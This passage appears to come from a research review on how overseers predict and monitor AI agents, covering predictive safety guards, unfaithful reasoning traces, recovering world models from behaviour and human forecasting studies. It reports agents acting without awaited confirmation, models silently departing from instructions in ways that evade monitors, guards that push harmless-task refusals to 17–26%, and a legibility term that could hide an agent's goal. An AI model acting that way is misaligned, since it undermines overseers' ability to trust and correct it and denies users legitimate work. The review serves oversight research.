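One-step predictions can be very accurate in well-structured text environments. Li and colleagues cite about 99% accuracy for models trained on simulated household and science tasks. If errors were independent, such a model would predict 20 steps in a row correctly about 82% of the time, and 50 steps about 61% of the time.

Real interfaces are harder to predict. In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, in words, what a phone will show after a tap. The model correctly answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 73% for GPT-5.1, 83% for people and about 50% for guessing.

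How fast errors seem to grow depends on the measure. *PatchWorld* (2026) tested a language model in seven text environments, feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point. The model's score for word overlap with the real text fell only from 0.64 to 0.59 by the fifth step. Word overlap can miss errors that matter to an overseer, because "the shop has charged your card" and "the shop has not charged your card" differ by one word. In the strategy game Diplomacy, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that after five steps most models almost never predicted the outcome exactly. Errors grew especially fast when the model also had to guess what the other players would do.

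Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, question whether agents should predict the results of their actions. Search results and program output depend on details the model doesn't have, and the agent can often just run the tool. They instead trained a model to classify a proposed step as essential, exploratory or unproductive. It scored 70.5% on a measure averaged over the three labels, against 59.9% for the best frontier model they tested. Skipping the prediction makes sense for a search query, but an overseer still needs it before a payment or a file deletion, because the real result comes too late to stop the action.

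### Using predictions to flag harmful actions

To catch harm, a guard has to predict a result and recognise that it is harmful. SeerGuard's model learned both. Its makers tested it on 204 recorded phone runs, half of them unsafe, and their published scores imply these rates:

| Model doing the checking | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SeerGuard's model | 79% | 40% |
| OS-Sentinel (rules and a language model) | 81% | 53% |
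| Qwen3-VL, without extra training | 64% | 27% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59% | 24% |
| MobileWorld (trained only to predict screens) | 51% | 21% |

MobileWorld and SeerGuard's model both started from Qwen3-VL. Training Qwen3-VL only to predict screens taught it nothing about which outcomes matter. The training improved its predictions slightly but made it flag fewer unsafe runs.

This test also gave the models the complete run, so it doesn't measure early warning. When the models had to name the step at which a run became unsafe, SeerGuard's model scored 0.36 on a scale where the exact step earns 1 and each step of error subtracts 0.2.

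In live use, SeerGuard checks the user's request and then every action. Published scores for three agents imply that it cut the share of risky tasks the agents completed from 37–46% to 13–16%. The share of harmless tasks that ended in a refusal rose from at most 1% to 17–26%.

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had several guards for computer agents label single steps in recorded web tasks as safe or unsafe. The SafePred guard, which predicts consequences first, was right 90.6% of the time and flagged 4.5% of safe steps. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which makes no such predictions, was right 89.4% of the time and flagged 2.5% of safe steps. If false alarms were independent, SafePred's rate would produce at least one in about 60% of harmless 20-step tasks.

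The paper doesn't report the share of unsafe steps that SafePred caught, and it can't be calculated from accuracy alone. SafePred's figures would imply that it caught 47% of unsafe steps if one step in ten were unsafe, and 79% if three in ten were.

SafePred provides little evidence on delayed harm, which prediction should be best at preventing. Its percentages correspond to 44 tasks, and the agent broke the rules in only three of them without a safeguard and in none with SafePred. A general safety instruction in the prompt also prevented all three violations, but the agent then completed almost no tasks.

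*JANUS* gives clearer evidence that writing out a prediction helps. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a guard to summarise where the agent's run is heading and then judge whether it is safe. They tested the same guard with and without its summary, and with a summary of what really happened next:

| What the guard judged from | Attacks that succeeded: AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed |
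|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 16.6% | 28.8% | 84.2% | 68.0% |
| The run so far | 7.8% | 12.8% | 16.3% | 55.7% |
| The run so far and its own forecast | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% | 68.0% |
| The run so far and the true future | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 68.0% |

With the forecast, the guard stopped more attacks and let more harmless work through. Removing the forecast from a guard trained to use it may exaggerate the benefit, but a version trained without forecasts did even worse. The results are success rates for attacks and tasks, so they don't translate directly into detection and false-alarm rates.

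The guard's foresight was weaker early in a run. On LPS-Bench, a test of long computer tasks, 49.8% of attacks succeeded when the guard had access to only the first quarter of the run, compared with 27.9% when it had access to half.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar weakness in predictions for later steps. Several models missed many more risky actions beyond the first step, although their overall accuracy hardly changed because most actions are harmless.

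They also tested a guard that checks each action and sends risky ones back to the agent. In the digital tasks, the guard raised all four agents' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used about six times as many tokens. In the household tasks, it raised the share of tasks confirmed as completed safely for only one agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash, from 20% to 33%. The other three did worse with the guard, some slightly and some clearly.

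The researchers then altered the guard's messages to one agent, Qwen3.5-27B. Replacing the guard's explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points, though the agent completed less of its work. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that agents don't use the content of predictions faithfully. Much of the effect has a simpler explanation, because four of the five alterations kept the guard's original verdict, which could still block risky actions. The fifth reversed the verdict. The agent's safety score then rose to 90 while its task score fell from 82 to 14, so it probably stayed safe by getting little done.

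Better one-step predictions might not have helped much either. When the researchers ran each action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the real result, the safety score was 84.7, almost the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions.

The predictive guard in *DreamGuard* (2026) estimates risk from a latent state, so an overseer could see its warning but not a description of the expected harm.

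### Predicted results, stated plans and reasoning

Before the cartridge order goes through, an overseer may see three texts:

- The predicted result: "The shop will charge £18."
- The stated plan: "I'll untick the box, then place the order."
- The reasoning: "The user wants one cartridge, so a subscription would be wrong."

The predicted result is an outcome forecast, and the stated plan is an action forecast. An overseer would look for the agent's goal in its reasoning, which is supposed to explain the choice.

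An overseer can easily mistake an option the agent is considering for a plan it has settled on. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent was arranging a group reservation while a question to the provider was still open. It wrote that checking with the provider first would be "an extra round trip but safer", then authorised and submitted the reservation without waiting. Its later reasoning included the decision to proceed, but an overseer who had stopped at the first remark would have predicted the wrong action. In another case, an agent took a prediction of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish, and published without checking further.

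Reading an agent's reasoning is useful for oversight only if the reasoning reflects what drives the action, an assumption that *Lie to Me* (2026) calls crucial. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 frontier models on judging sentiment and solving maths problems. In most general-purpose models, a written step was necessary for the answer less than 18% of the time. Some models trained to reason with reinforcement learning depended on their steps much more, and 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's steps on maths problems were necessary. An unnecessary step may still be true, since a model can reach the answer without it and still explain the answer correctly.

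Reasoning can also leave out the decision that matters. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that had to stay faithful to a source text. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o most often failed by reasoning about the document's structure and then departing from the source without saying so. According to the paper, open arguments like Claude's are dangerous for a monitor because they look responsible. But an overseer who also has the user's instructions could use such an argument to predict the departure, whereas GPT-4o's traces give no warning. When a model explicitly reasoned towards staying faithful, it almost always did.

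Neither study of reasoning tested agents that click, buy or delete things, so it is uncertain how well their rates apply to such agents. The closest measurement for stated plans is how often the game-playing agents in Tycho followed recommendations, and that rate varied widely. An overseer can build a similar record for any agent by comparing its stated plans with its next actions, and its predicted results with the screens that follow. A prediction that leads the guard to block an action is harder to check, because the action is never taken and there is no actual result to compare with the prediction.

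## Recovering a world model from behaviour alone

Sometimes an overseer has only an agent's behaviour to go on, because a company keeps the agent's internal numbers private and the agent writes down neither predictions nor plans. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proved two results about how much behaviour reveals. If the overseer can set the agent's goals and the agent is good at long tasks, its choices show roughly how likely each action is to lead to each result. But even a complete record of behaviour may not show an overseer who can only watch what the agent will do once its surroundings change.

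In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that reliably achieves goals with many steps must encode an accurate model of its environment. They also give a procedure for recovering that model from the agent's goals and actions. This is the inverse of planning, which derives actions from a model and a goal.

An observer needs to know an agent's goal to recover its world model from behaviour, because nobody can recover both without further assumptions (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). In the office, a far-sighted robot takes the short route whenever the risk of breaking the vase, multiplied by the cost c, is below 3. Someone who sees it take that route can't tell whether it believes the risk is 10% and has c = 20, or believes the risk is 1% and has c = 200. If the robot then learned that the risk is 12%, it would keep to the short route with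 c = 20 but switch with c = 200.

### Either-or goals

To find out what risk the robot's choices imply, an overseer can give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. Suppose that the robot can fetch a new vase after each accident. It may either

- turn left first, then go down the short corridor 25 times and break at most k vases, or
- turn right first, then go down the short corridor 25 times and break more than k vases.

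The first turn shows which of these the robot is attempting. If the true risk is 10%, the chances of success are:

| k | At most k vases broken | More than k vases broken | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 93% | right |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | right |
| 2 | 54% | 46% | left |
| 3 | 76% | 24% | left |

The best possible robot switches from right to left at k = 2. Dividing 2 by the 25 trips gives an estimate of 8%, close to the true 10%. If the risk were 40%, the robot would switch at k = 10. In general, it switches at the median number of accidents, which is always close to the true probability times the number of trips.

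The theorem allows a failure rate δ, so the agent must achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. With δ = 0.1, the robot still has to turn left at k = 2, because turning right would succeed 46% of the time and it needs at least 48%, which is 90% of the best possible 54%. With δ = 0.15, it could turn right at k = 2 and switch at k = 3, which would give an estimate of 12%.

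The overseer needs to see only the first turn, so no vase has to break. But one of the two options consists of causing accidents, and an agent that refused to consider it would not meet the theorem's conditions. The overseer must also repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and result. If each question halves the range of k, each combination takes about five questions. An environment with only 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations, so it would take about 10,000 questions.

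The proof also relies on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the complete state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- The agent has a failure rate of at most δ on the either-or goals that the procedure uses, each of which involves up to n sub-goals in order. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for all goals of that length, but only for simplicity.

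The robot needs a supply of vases because the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover harm that nobody can undo. The last condition is hard to check, because to measure δ an overseer has to know the best possible success rate, and working that out usually requires a model of the environment.

### Why rare events are the hardest to recover

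Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a true probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each trip down the corridor counts as two sub-goals, entering it and getting the required result. The first turn adds one more, so 25 trips make n = 51. With δ = 0.1, the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105. For a probability of 0.01, it is at most √(0.0198 / 45), or about 0.021, which is about twice the probability itself.

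In the office, for example, if the risk is 1%, the chance of no accident in 25 trips is 78%, so the best robot turns left even at k = 0, just as it would if accidents were impossible. The overseer estimates any risk below about 2.7% as zero.

Longer goals allow more accurate estimates, but the number of sub-goals needed grows quickly as the risk gets smaller. To guarantee an estimate of a 1% risk to within half its size, the overseer needs an agent that can handle goals with about 880 sub-goals. For a risk of one in a million, the agent must handle about nine million. Many disasters are rare, so the method is weakest on the probabilities that an overseer may care about most. The agent may not have learned these probabilities either. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent can meet their conditions without having learned every unlikely transition.

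### A test with 20 states

To try out a simplified version of the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible results in any state. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
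|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The procedure worked anyway, which suggests that an agent only needs to be competent on average. Two later papers prove versions of the theorem for this case. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) covers agents that choose partly at random, and *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) shows that competence over a particular range of tasks implies a partial world model.

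Beyond a depth of 100, longer goals hardly reduced the error. The remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience had tried each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a 20% probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

Although the procedure had access only to the agents' choices, the test was easy because each agent had an explicit world model and planned with it. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports a harder test on agents that had no explicit world model and controlled a simulated robot arm called Reacher. Agents that scored higher encoded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between score and model error. A policy trained inside the recovered model was close to optimal on three tasks, although the original agent had trained only on reaching positions. But this method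 uses the agent's estimates of the future reward for each action, which an overseer can't get by watching the agent.

Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need an accurate model. To reach a target in one step, an agent has to know which action is most likely to get there, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices place no bounds on any transition probability. They consider an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the choices give no information about them.

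### Hidden states and random choices

The original theorem already covered environments with an element of chance, but not agents that choose at random or that see only part of the state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to both. The price is a looser bound. For N trips, it is

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1 / N, with L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

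For 25 trips and δ = 0.1, L is about 0.81, and the two bounds compare as follows:

| True probability | Largest error, original theorem | Largest error, Cifuentes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.138 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.087 |

A 1% risk could therefore look like a risk of almost 10%. The new theorem also requires δ to be below one half, because an agent with a higher failure rate could choose between the two options by coin toss every time and reveal nothing.

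The extension to hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually enter the corridor 25 times without knowing where it is. It only has to know, before its first turn, which option is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent can observe, and might fail if slow progress were penalised. The result is therefore weak evidence about real agents with a limited view of their surroundings.

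Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most two vases broken in 25 trips" covers 326 possible orders of accidents and safe trips, and the original proof counts each as a separate alternative. The new proof needs only two alternatives, such as three accidents in a row or 20 safe trips in a row. The theorem therefore applies to less capable agents, but the goals remain unusual. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) objects that the original class of goals "feels unnatural" and studies agents that maximize reward instead.

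Another difficulty is that the bound becomes tight only for long goals, where agents are least reliable. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal can't hold its failure rate to any fixed level below 1 as goals get longer. They propose testing the agent on one transition at a time. An auditor who already knows a transition's true probability certifies the transition if the agent's choices fit that probability. In a maze with 625 positions, an agent consistently found a key and then a door when both lay on certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when its targets lay on transitions that had failed the test.

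Such a certificate shows an overseer where the agent is likely to behave as if it had the correct map. It doesn't explain failures elsewhere, because Lu, Wu and colleagues can't tell whether a wrong model or poor planning caused them. They also prove that if an agent falls short of the required success rate, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour reaches that rate. An overseer who simply looks for a model that makes the agent's behaviour sensible may therefore find the wrong one.

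### An encoded model is not a plan

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A robot that looked up its first turn in a table would give the same answers as one that imagined all 25 trips. The overseer would recover the same probabilities from both, but the robot with the table would have no plan. Finding out whether an agent plans requires examining its internals, as researchers did when they probed the Sokoban agent DRC. Probes may also find knowledge that the theorem misses, for example in an agent that knows its environment well but plans badly.

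The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the procedure recovers the environment's true probabilities. But to forecast the agent's actions, an overseer needs the agent's own probabilities, even where they are wrong, as with the office robot's outdated map. Richens and colleagues show that the same questions recover these if the agent's choices are nearly the best according to its own model. The overseer then has to assume that the agent's choices are consistent with its model, instead of assuming that it succeeds, and can't easily check this from outside.

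Even a perfect map would not reveal the agent's own goal, because the overseer set the goals for the test. It could still be valuable where the agent knows more about the world than people do, and Richens and colleagues hope it could supply the accurate models that some safety proposals require. This is still a distant prospect. *Math for AI safety* lists the recovery of world models from behaviour as an open problem, partly because the procedure for a related theorem needs unlimited, exact answers from the agent. It also raises the question of whose variables the recovered model should use, since the overseer in the office example has to think of vases before asking about them.

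The recovered model can also leave out causes. Suppose two gauges on a machine always move together. The transition probabilities may be the same whether the first gauge drives the second or the second drives the first, so an agent can achieve all its goals without knowing which is true. The difference matters only when somebody holds one gauge in place.

### Two models that fit the same patients

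The second result concerns interventions of this kind. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt describe an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible. The overseer knows this goal and has complete statistics on how patients with good and poor blood pressure respond to each treatment. The AI's beliefs about the treatments' effects match these statistics exactly, an assumption the paper calls *grounding*.

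There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows which treatments help each type, first as things stand and then with the second drug, according to two models that the AI might have:

| Type | Usual blood pressure | Without the second drug, both models | With it, model 1 | With it, model 2 |
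|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | B | B | B |
| 2 | poor | B | neither | A |
| 3 | poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | good | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | poor | neither | B | A |
| Share helped | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

Both models fit the existing records perfectly, and both make B the better treatment for patients in general. With the second drug, an AI with model 1 would still choose B, while one with model 2 would choose A. An overseer can't tell from the records which model the AI has. The two models disagree only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was poor in every record, so no record shows how these patients respond when their blood pressure is good.

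The records narrow the possibilities a little. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients and already have good blood pressure. B helps both types and A helps only type 4, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points. The remaining 60% of patients could all favour B or all favour A, so B's total lead, as the AI sees it, must lie between 20 − 60 = −40 and 20 + 60 = 80 points. This range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the overseer can't rule out either treatment.

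If 80% of patients already had good blood pressure and responded in the same proportions, B would lead by 40 points among them. The other 20% could shift the overall result by at most 20 points, so B would win under every model that fits the records. An overseer can therefore forecast the AI's choice after an intervention that creates an already common situation where one option was clearly better.

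### Ruling decisions out

The paper defines two degrees of predictability in a new situation. An AI is *weakly predictable* if the overseer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better under every model that fits the records. It is *strongly predictable* if the overseer can rule out all decisions but one. With two treatments, the definitions are equivalent. With three, the overseer might be able to rule out a harmful one without knowing which of the others the AI will choose, in which case weak predictability is enough for safety.

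These results assume that the AI has exactly the right beliefs about its old environment, always picks the best option and has the goal the overseer thinks it has. Relaxing these assumptions makes the forecast less certain. If the AI's beliefs may differ slightly from the records, B's lead could be anywhere from −55 to 88 points, rather than −40 to 80. If the AI has instead learned its own measure of health, which shows a good result in at least 90% of the cases where the patient really improved, the range is −64 to 82. If nothing connects its measure with the real one, the overseer can't use the records to predict its choice.

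The same is true if the AI learns that something has changed but not how. The overseer then can't rule out any decision, however many records there are. The overseer also can't tell from behaviour whether the AI regards its decisions as fair, because any behaviour is compatible with the AI thinking they are. Fair here means that the AI would expect the same outcome for a patient who belonged to a different group.

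Records from hospitals that have already changed some of the relevant conditions can narrow the range, as long as the AI's beliefs match those records too. Knowing part of the causal structure can also narrow it, for example knowing that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once the overseer accounts for a recorded fact such as age.

Looking inside the AI could help more. In the medical example, the overseer needs to know only how the AI expects types 2, 3 and 5 to respond when their blood pressure is good. If the AI had a readable world model, the overseer could look this up or run the model with blood pressure fixed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* presents its results as an argument for designing or recovering such models. But the overseer's reading of the model would have to be reliable on this point, and the AI would have to act on what the model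 contains. As with changing a language model's prompt, it may be simpler to describe a patient who takes both drugs and see which treatment the AI picks, but this works only for changes the overseer thinks to test.

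## Whether people predict an agent better when they can see its model

A readable model helps an overseer only if it lets them forecast the agent's behavior better. In a few experiments with strategy games, explanations drawn from a causal model raised the share of correct forecasts by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. But the agents in those experiments had no world model of their own, so people saw one that researchers had fitted to the agents' play. The studies that showed people an agent's own model tested whether people could explain a failure or find a fault, but not whether they could forecast what the agent would do.

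### Asking a StarCraft agent why

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues studied an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a game in which players build bases and armies. They drew a graph of which quantities affect which. For example, more barracks lead to more soldiers, who destroy more enemy units. A program then learned the strength of each effect from the agent's play.

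Participants watched five clips and could ask why the agent took one action or didn't take another. If they asked why it hadn't built barracks, the explanation was that it needed more supply depots to pursue its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. Unlike the map of the office, such an explanation includes the agent's goal.

The 120 participants then watched eight new clips and chose the agent's next action after each. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who never guessed would score 8 out of 16. The four groups of 30 scored as follows:

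| What the group saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clips only | 8.5 |
| Clips and the quantity each action was likely to increase | 9.0 |
| Clips and detailed causal explanations | 10.2 |
| Clips and short causal explanations | 10.9 |

The short explanations raised people's accuracy in predicting the agent from 53% to 68%. The detailed explanations did not reliably improve accuracy over the clips alone. Neither version significantly increased people's trust in the agent.

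An algorithm that used the same causal model predicted 94.7% of the agent's actions. The test was different, but the result suggests that the model contained a lot of useful information that people didn't get from it.

### Adding a later action

A causal graph shows what an action could lead to, but not which of those possibilities the agent will pursue. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore adds to its explanations a later action that the current action makes possible, such as attacking after training soldiers. A neural network predicts this later action from recorded play. The idea came from 30 people's written explanations of an agent's behaviour, which mostly referred to something the agent would do next.

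Another 90 people each tried three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation in each, and answered four questions per scenario:

| Scenario | Correct with no explanation | With causal explanation | With causal explanation and later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

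The striking result in the last row comes from a scenario in which participants had to choose their own next move to help the agent, rather than predict what the agent would do. In the other two scenarios, participants clearly did better with the full explanation than with none, but the 7 to 9 points that the later action added could be due to chance. The benefit of causal explanations alone was also less certain than in the first study.

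Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, found a larger effect in a much smaller group of eight people, who had played strategy games for more than 1,000 hours on average. Participants saw a position in MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, and predicted what would happen a few steps later. All eight answers were correct when participants had a graph of how the numbers of each type of unit affected one another. Without the graph, four of eight were correct, although participants could look back at earlier positions and see how much each feature of the position mattered.

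The researchers call this evidence exploratory. Each person seems to have answered one question with the graph and a different one without it, which would mean that four people did better with it and nobody did worse. If the graph made no difference, there would be a one in eight chance that four such people all did better with it or all did better without it. Participants also gave high ratings for trust, but one at first mistook a trade-off between two types of unit for a contradiction, and understood it only after the experimenter explained.

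### Showing what the agent expected to see

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses DreamerV3, which has a world model, and trains a second model alongside it that runs backwards. Given an action and its result, this second model generates the scene that should have come before. If the agent does something unexpected, a user can see what the world would have had to look like for the agent to do what the user wanted.

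The agent had to make coffee in a small simulated world, following an invented recipe that might include lava. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object, which made the agent fail or waste time. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of each run, and 37 of them also saw the scene the agent had expected at each snapshot. Everyone had to identify the object and what had happened to it, and a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

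Pictures of the expected scenes raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 65%. People also reported more satisfaction and trust, found the task less demanding, and took no more time. In the hardest case, where the missing object wasn't part of the recipe, only 27% found the cause with the pictures, compared with 3% without them.

This is good evidence that a world model can help people explain a failure, but the participants already knew that the agent had failed. The researchers had also deliberately trained each agent in a world that never changed, so its expected scene looked much like the room before they tampered with it. Participants could compare that scene with the altered room. An agent trained in varied surroundings might not have such a definite expectation.

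### Liking an explanation is different from using it

Trust and satisfaction rose with performance in Singh and colleagues' study, but measuring them is a poor substitute for testing performance. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which sound relevant but contain no useful information. People were equally satisfied with the agent in both cases, but they performed no better with placebic explanations than with none. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two kinds of explanation.

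People may prefer a format that helps them less. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's behaviour from its decision rules, written as a tree, as text or as a program. They predicted better with the tree than with text, but preferred the text. But people with little computing experience did better with one version of the text than with the tree or the program. An overseer without that experience might therefore gain more from a plain description of a world model than from the same model written as code.

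A better understanding doesn't always improve predictions either. In *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (2024), redesigned explanations gave 69 participants a more accurate idea of how a system worked but didn't improve their predictions of what it would do. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), highlighting the objects that influenced a Pac-Man agent's decisions didn't help people predict its moves any better than plain screenshots did.

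Information about the agent's goal may matter more. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) showed some participants the rewards an agent expected from each action, broken down by source. Only eight people in the whole study noticed a subtle fault the agent had learned in training, and all eight had seen the expected rewards.

### People predict other people better

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) provides a useful baseline because it tested how well people predict an agent without seeing its model. After practising landing a simulated spacecraft, 119 people watched the first half to three quarters of recorded landings and guessed whether each would succeed. An AI had flown half of the landings and a person the other half, and both succeeded equally often.

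Participants correctly predicted 67% of the human landings and 58% of the AI's. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, always guessing "success" would have predicted the AI's slightly better than participants did. The gap between human and AI landings was about the same whether or not participants knew which was flying. The AI was probably harder to predict because its technique was unusual. It touched down outside the landing area and slid in, whereas people tended to steady the craft above the area first.

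Participants didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. Those who flew better were more confident in their forecasts, but no more accurate. So an overseer's skill at a task, or confidence about it, is weak evidence that they can anticipate an AI doing the same task.

### Agents that are easier to anticipate

A designer can change how an unusual agent behaves instead of explaining the agent. *Legible* behaviour reveals the agent's goal early, while *expectation-matching* behaviour follows the course an observer would predict. These can conflict, because the action that best reveals a goal may not be the one an observer expects.

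Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, describe an agent that can aim for either. Besides its own decision model, it has a copy that represents what the observer believes about it. Comparing the goals in the two models measures legibility, and comparing the plans measures predictability. To make an agent more legible, they add a term to the value of each action:

legible value = ordinary value + α log P(true policy | state, action)

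Here P is the probability the observer would assign to the agent's real policy after seeing the action, and α sets how much legibility counts.

Suppose the office robot is going to a desk, but an observer thinks it equally likely that it is going to the printer. A robot going to the desk goes straight on 60% of the time and left 40%. One going to the printer goes straight on 40% of the time, left 5% and right 55%. Going straight on raises the observer's probability for the desk only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%, while going left raises it to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05) = 89%. If going straight on is worth 6 and going left is worth 5, then:

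- with α = 1, straight on scores 5.5 and left 4.9, so the robot goes straight on
- with α = 5, straight on scores 3.4 and left 4.4, so it goes left

Persiani and Hellström tested this on an agent that had to get through tunnels, walking on one colour as much as possible and avoiding obstacles. The legible agent kept away from colours that would suggest a different goal:

| α | Legibility | Tunnels completed without hitting an obstacle |
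|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 87% |

At the highest setting, legibility was 1.7 times the original, but the agent failed in 13% of tunnels instead of 1%. Setting α = 1 gave most of the gain with a much smaller loss in performance. These figures come from a simulated observer with a fixed list of possible policies, so they don't show how much better a person would predict the agent. An agent whose goal isn't on the list could still mislead the observer. A negative α could also conceal the agent's goal, because it favours actions that make the true policy look less likely.

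Experiments with people suggest that an agent can make itself easier to predict. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) tested robots that chose their first one or two actions to reveal the rest of the plan. After seeing two actions, people were best at predicting the robot designed to reveal its plan in two. Before seeing any, they were best at predicting a robot that took the most efficient route, as they expected it to. Some found the revealing robot's inefficient first two actions confusing or frustrating.

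An agent can avoid the detour by announcing part of its plan. Persiani and Hellström describe a user study in which participants guessed a robot's goal much sooner when it announced its most informative actions first instead of going through the plan in order. On average, the most informative actions were those that directly achieved part of the goal. Such announcements work only if the robot follows the plan it announced.

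### Looking for danger in rules and search trees

In the experiments so far, people mostly answered questions about ordinary actions. An overseer also has to notice when a set of rules permits something harmful, and Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found in *STL* that people did this badly. They gave 62 people formal rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid and asked them to decide whether every plan that satisfied the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy them.

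Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People usually recognised valid rules, but were more often wrong than right about rules that allowed a loss. Writing the rules in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were especially overconfident. The rule sets contained only 17 to 49 symbols, so they were far smaller than PoE-World's 4,000 lines of code.

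Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that called such rules interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than their authors.

Experts can find faults in a search tree if they know roughly where to look. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021), five of an agent's developers examined its searches in a strategy game. Looking only two decisions ahead, the agent considered up to 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 futures. In about four hours, the developers found several errors in the agent's learned world model, such as a damaged base regaining health, which the game doesn't allow.

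They found the error by starting with games the agent lost and looking just before its estimated chance of winning collapsed. An overseer watching a live game wouldn't know in advance when that collapse would come. Once they had found the error, they wrote a script that detected it in four of six lost games. This supports searching a tree with code, although someone first has to know what to search for.

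Following a fixed procedure also helps people find an agent's faults. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested people on the same game. All of them could see the agent's full reasoning, but some also followed a review process in which they recorded what happened at each decision and why. Those people were almost six times as likely as the others to find any particular fault, so access to the search tree was evidently not enough by itself.

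None of these studies planted a harmful plan in a long program or a large search tree and tested whether people could find it before the agent acted. The faults in the trees were errors in the agent's reasoning, which participants looked for after the game. Nor did any of the studies compare people with an AI given the same material. A trained network can forecast Sokoban moves from a planner's rollouts, and a language model can read 4,000 lines much faster than a person, but neither fact shows that an AI would notice the one branch that contains a harmful plan. A direct test would give people and an AI the same programs and trees, only some of which contain a harmful plan, and count the plans each found, their false alarms and the time they took.

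## Proposals to check an AI's plans against a readable world model

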